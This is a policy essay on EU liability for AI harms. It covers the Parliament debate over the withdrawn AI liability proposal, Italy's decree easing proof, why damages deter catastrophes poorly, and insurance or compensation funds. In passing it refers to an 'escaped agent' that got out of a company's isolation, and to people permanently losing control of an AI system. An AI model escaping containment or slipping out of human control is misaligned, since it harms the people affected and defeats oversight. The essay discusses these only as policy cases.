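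Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which do not apply yet. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that she also objected to demands for more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones. Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the withdrawal on "big reluctance" among national governments, and said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover part of the problem.

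The new directive already treats a defective AI product much like a defective phone charger, so the comparison with phone chargers is a weaker argument than it sounds. But van Sparrentak's demand about testing addresses a real gap, as the case of the escaped agent shows.

Kokalari's appeal to the AI Act has a similar weakness. Soares also reports Brando Benifei's objection that fines can punish a company without giving the victims anything. Kokalari could more convincingly argue that the Product Liability Directive has only just begun to apply, and that legislators should see how courts use it before they add to it. This argument is sensible for the deleted files but less so for the blackout, because the directive's text clearly excludes businesses and pure economic loss, and waiting for judgments will not change that.

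The dispute partly crosses party lines. Axel Voss is in the same political group as Kokalari, yet he and Benifei have asked the Commission to update and reintroduce the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc writes, citing Politico.

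A 2025 study for the Parliament by the law professor Andrea Bertolini goes further than reviving the old text. It finds the existing rules inadequate for complex and autonomous AI (CADE, *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*) and recommends a special regime of liability without fault for high-risk AI systems (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). That regime would help someone injured by an AI safety component in a waterworks, but it would cover the general assistant that an attacker used against the grid only if legislators also moved away from the AI Act's definition of high risk.

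### Italy goes ahead alone

Italy has legislated without waiting for the EU, and its Legislative Decree 160/2026 has been in force since 30 September. From Mondaq's account, the decree appears to resemble the withdrawn EU proposal in several ways and to be broader in others.

The decree creates no liability without fault, but it makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose logs, technical documents and records of its risk management. If the company refuses without good reason, the court can treat the claimant's version of the facts as admitted. If damage follows a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the company shows otherwise. A certificate of conformity with the Act does not by itself protect the company.

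The disclosure rules are not limited to high-risk systems or to consumers. If the blackout happened in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, the factory could argue that the assistant's provider had neglected its duties under Article 55 and ask the court to presume the causal link. The provider could object that the decree deals with AI systems, whereas Article 55 deals with models. The factory would also have to prove the breach, and to obtain documents it would first have to show a plausible link between the assistant's output and the blackout.

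A blackout can cross borders, however. If the same attack cut power to two factories a few kilometres apart, one in South Tyrol and one in Austria, the presumption might help only the one in South Tyrol. Companies would also face different rules of evidence over the same event. Lagodinsky warned about this fragmentation, which gives even a business-friendly government a reason to want common rules.

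### Why damages deter disasters poorly

Liability is supposed to prevent harm as well as pay for it. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to spend money on safety, and no regulator has to tell it how. This works in the deleted files example, at least if most victims join the claim, because the company could afford to pay €200 million but would rather spend a little on testing.

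Liability works much less well when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company's model will contribute to a catastrophe costing €200 billion. A €50 million safeguard would remove the risk, and the company has assets of €20 billion.

| | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 0.001 × €200 billion | €200 million |
| Company | 0.001 × €20 billion | €20 million |

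The safeguard costs €50 million and is worth four times that to society. But because the company can lose no more than €20 billion, the safeguard would spare it an expected loss of only €20 million, so on purely financial grounds it would not buy it. The directive removes legal limits on compensation, but this does not change the result, because bankruptcy still limits what the company pays.

The real incentive would be even weaker, because victims might be unable to prove their case or find out which model the attacker used, and businesses and unpaid workers could not claim under the directive. If only half of such disasters led to a successful claim, the company's expected loss would fall to €10 million.

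Money also cannot make up for some losses. Compensation for a death can help relatives but not the person who died, and no sum would restore a society after a pandemic that killed a tenth of its people. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no court left to order compensation.

Companies have other reasons to avoid disasters, including their reputation and their employees' consciences. Liability for smaller accidents can also help, since the isolation that keeps an agent out of one company's server may also keep it out of a power grid. Disclosure in such cases could reveal dangerous habits before they cause something worse. But damages probably reduce catastrophic risk mainly through these side effects.

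### Would compulsory insurance or a fund help?

One answer to the problem of bankruptcy is to require companies to buy insurance. Suppose the law required the company in the example to carry €60 billion of cover. An insurer whose premium covered only the expected payout would charge €60 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, so the company would save €10 million by buying the €50 million safeguard. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect safety tests before offering cover, which would add private supervisors to the few public ones.

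This depends on insurers being able to tell a good safeguard from a bad one, which they may not be able to do. They also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. One flaw in a popular model could cause damage in many countries at once, so insurers could not rely on spreading the risk among unrelated customers. They might refuse to offer €60 billion of cover at any price. Liability insurance also pays only what the company legally owes, so it would not compensate the factory or the waiter unless the law let them claim. Italy's decree lets victims sue a company's insurer directly, but only within the limits of the policy.

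A fund could pay victims even if nobody could identify the model. Every EU country already has a motor insurance scheme that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. On a small scale, Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive similarly lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable under the directive. But these schemes are for people injured by defective products, so the family in the blackout might still have to show that the assistant was defective.

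The directive also excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international liability conventions. Those conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault and require it to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. They show that governments can design special rules for rare disasters, but a nuclear plant is an easier case because people know where it is and who runs it. When an attacker uses AI to cause a blackout, investigators can't tell from the blackout itself which model the attacker used.

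Any fund would be hard to make large enough. If fifteen developers each paid in €100 million a year, they would need more than 130 years to collect €200 billion, so governments would have to cover most of the cost of a catastrophe in the fund's early years. Still, one year's contributions of €1.5 billion could pay for urgent medical care and housing within weeks, while a lawsuit would take years.

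A fund would also do little to prevent disasters if every developer paid the same amount, because careful companies would help pay for careless ones. Contributions would have to rise with the danger of a company's models and fall with the quality of its safeguards. Someone would have to judge both, and the AI Office's small unit for evaluating models already struggles to do this.
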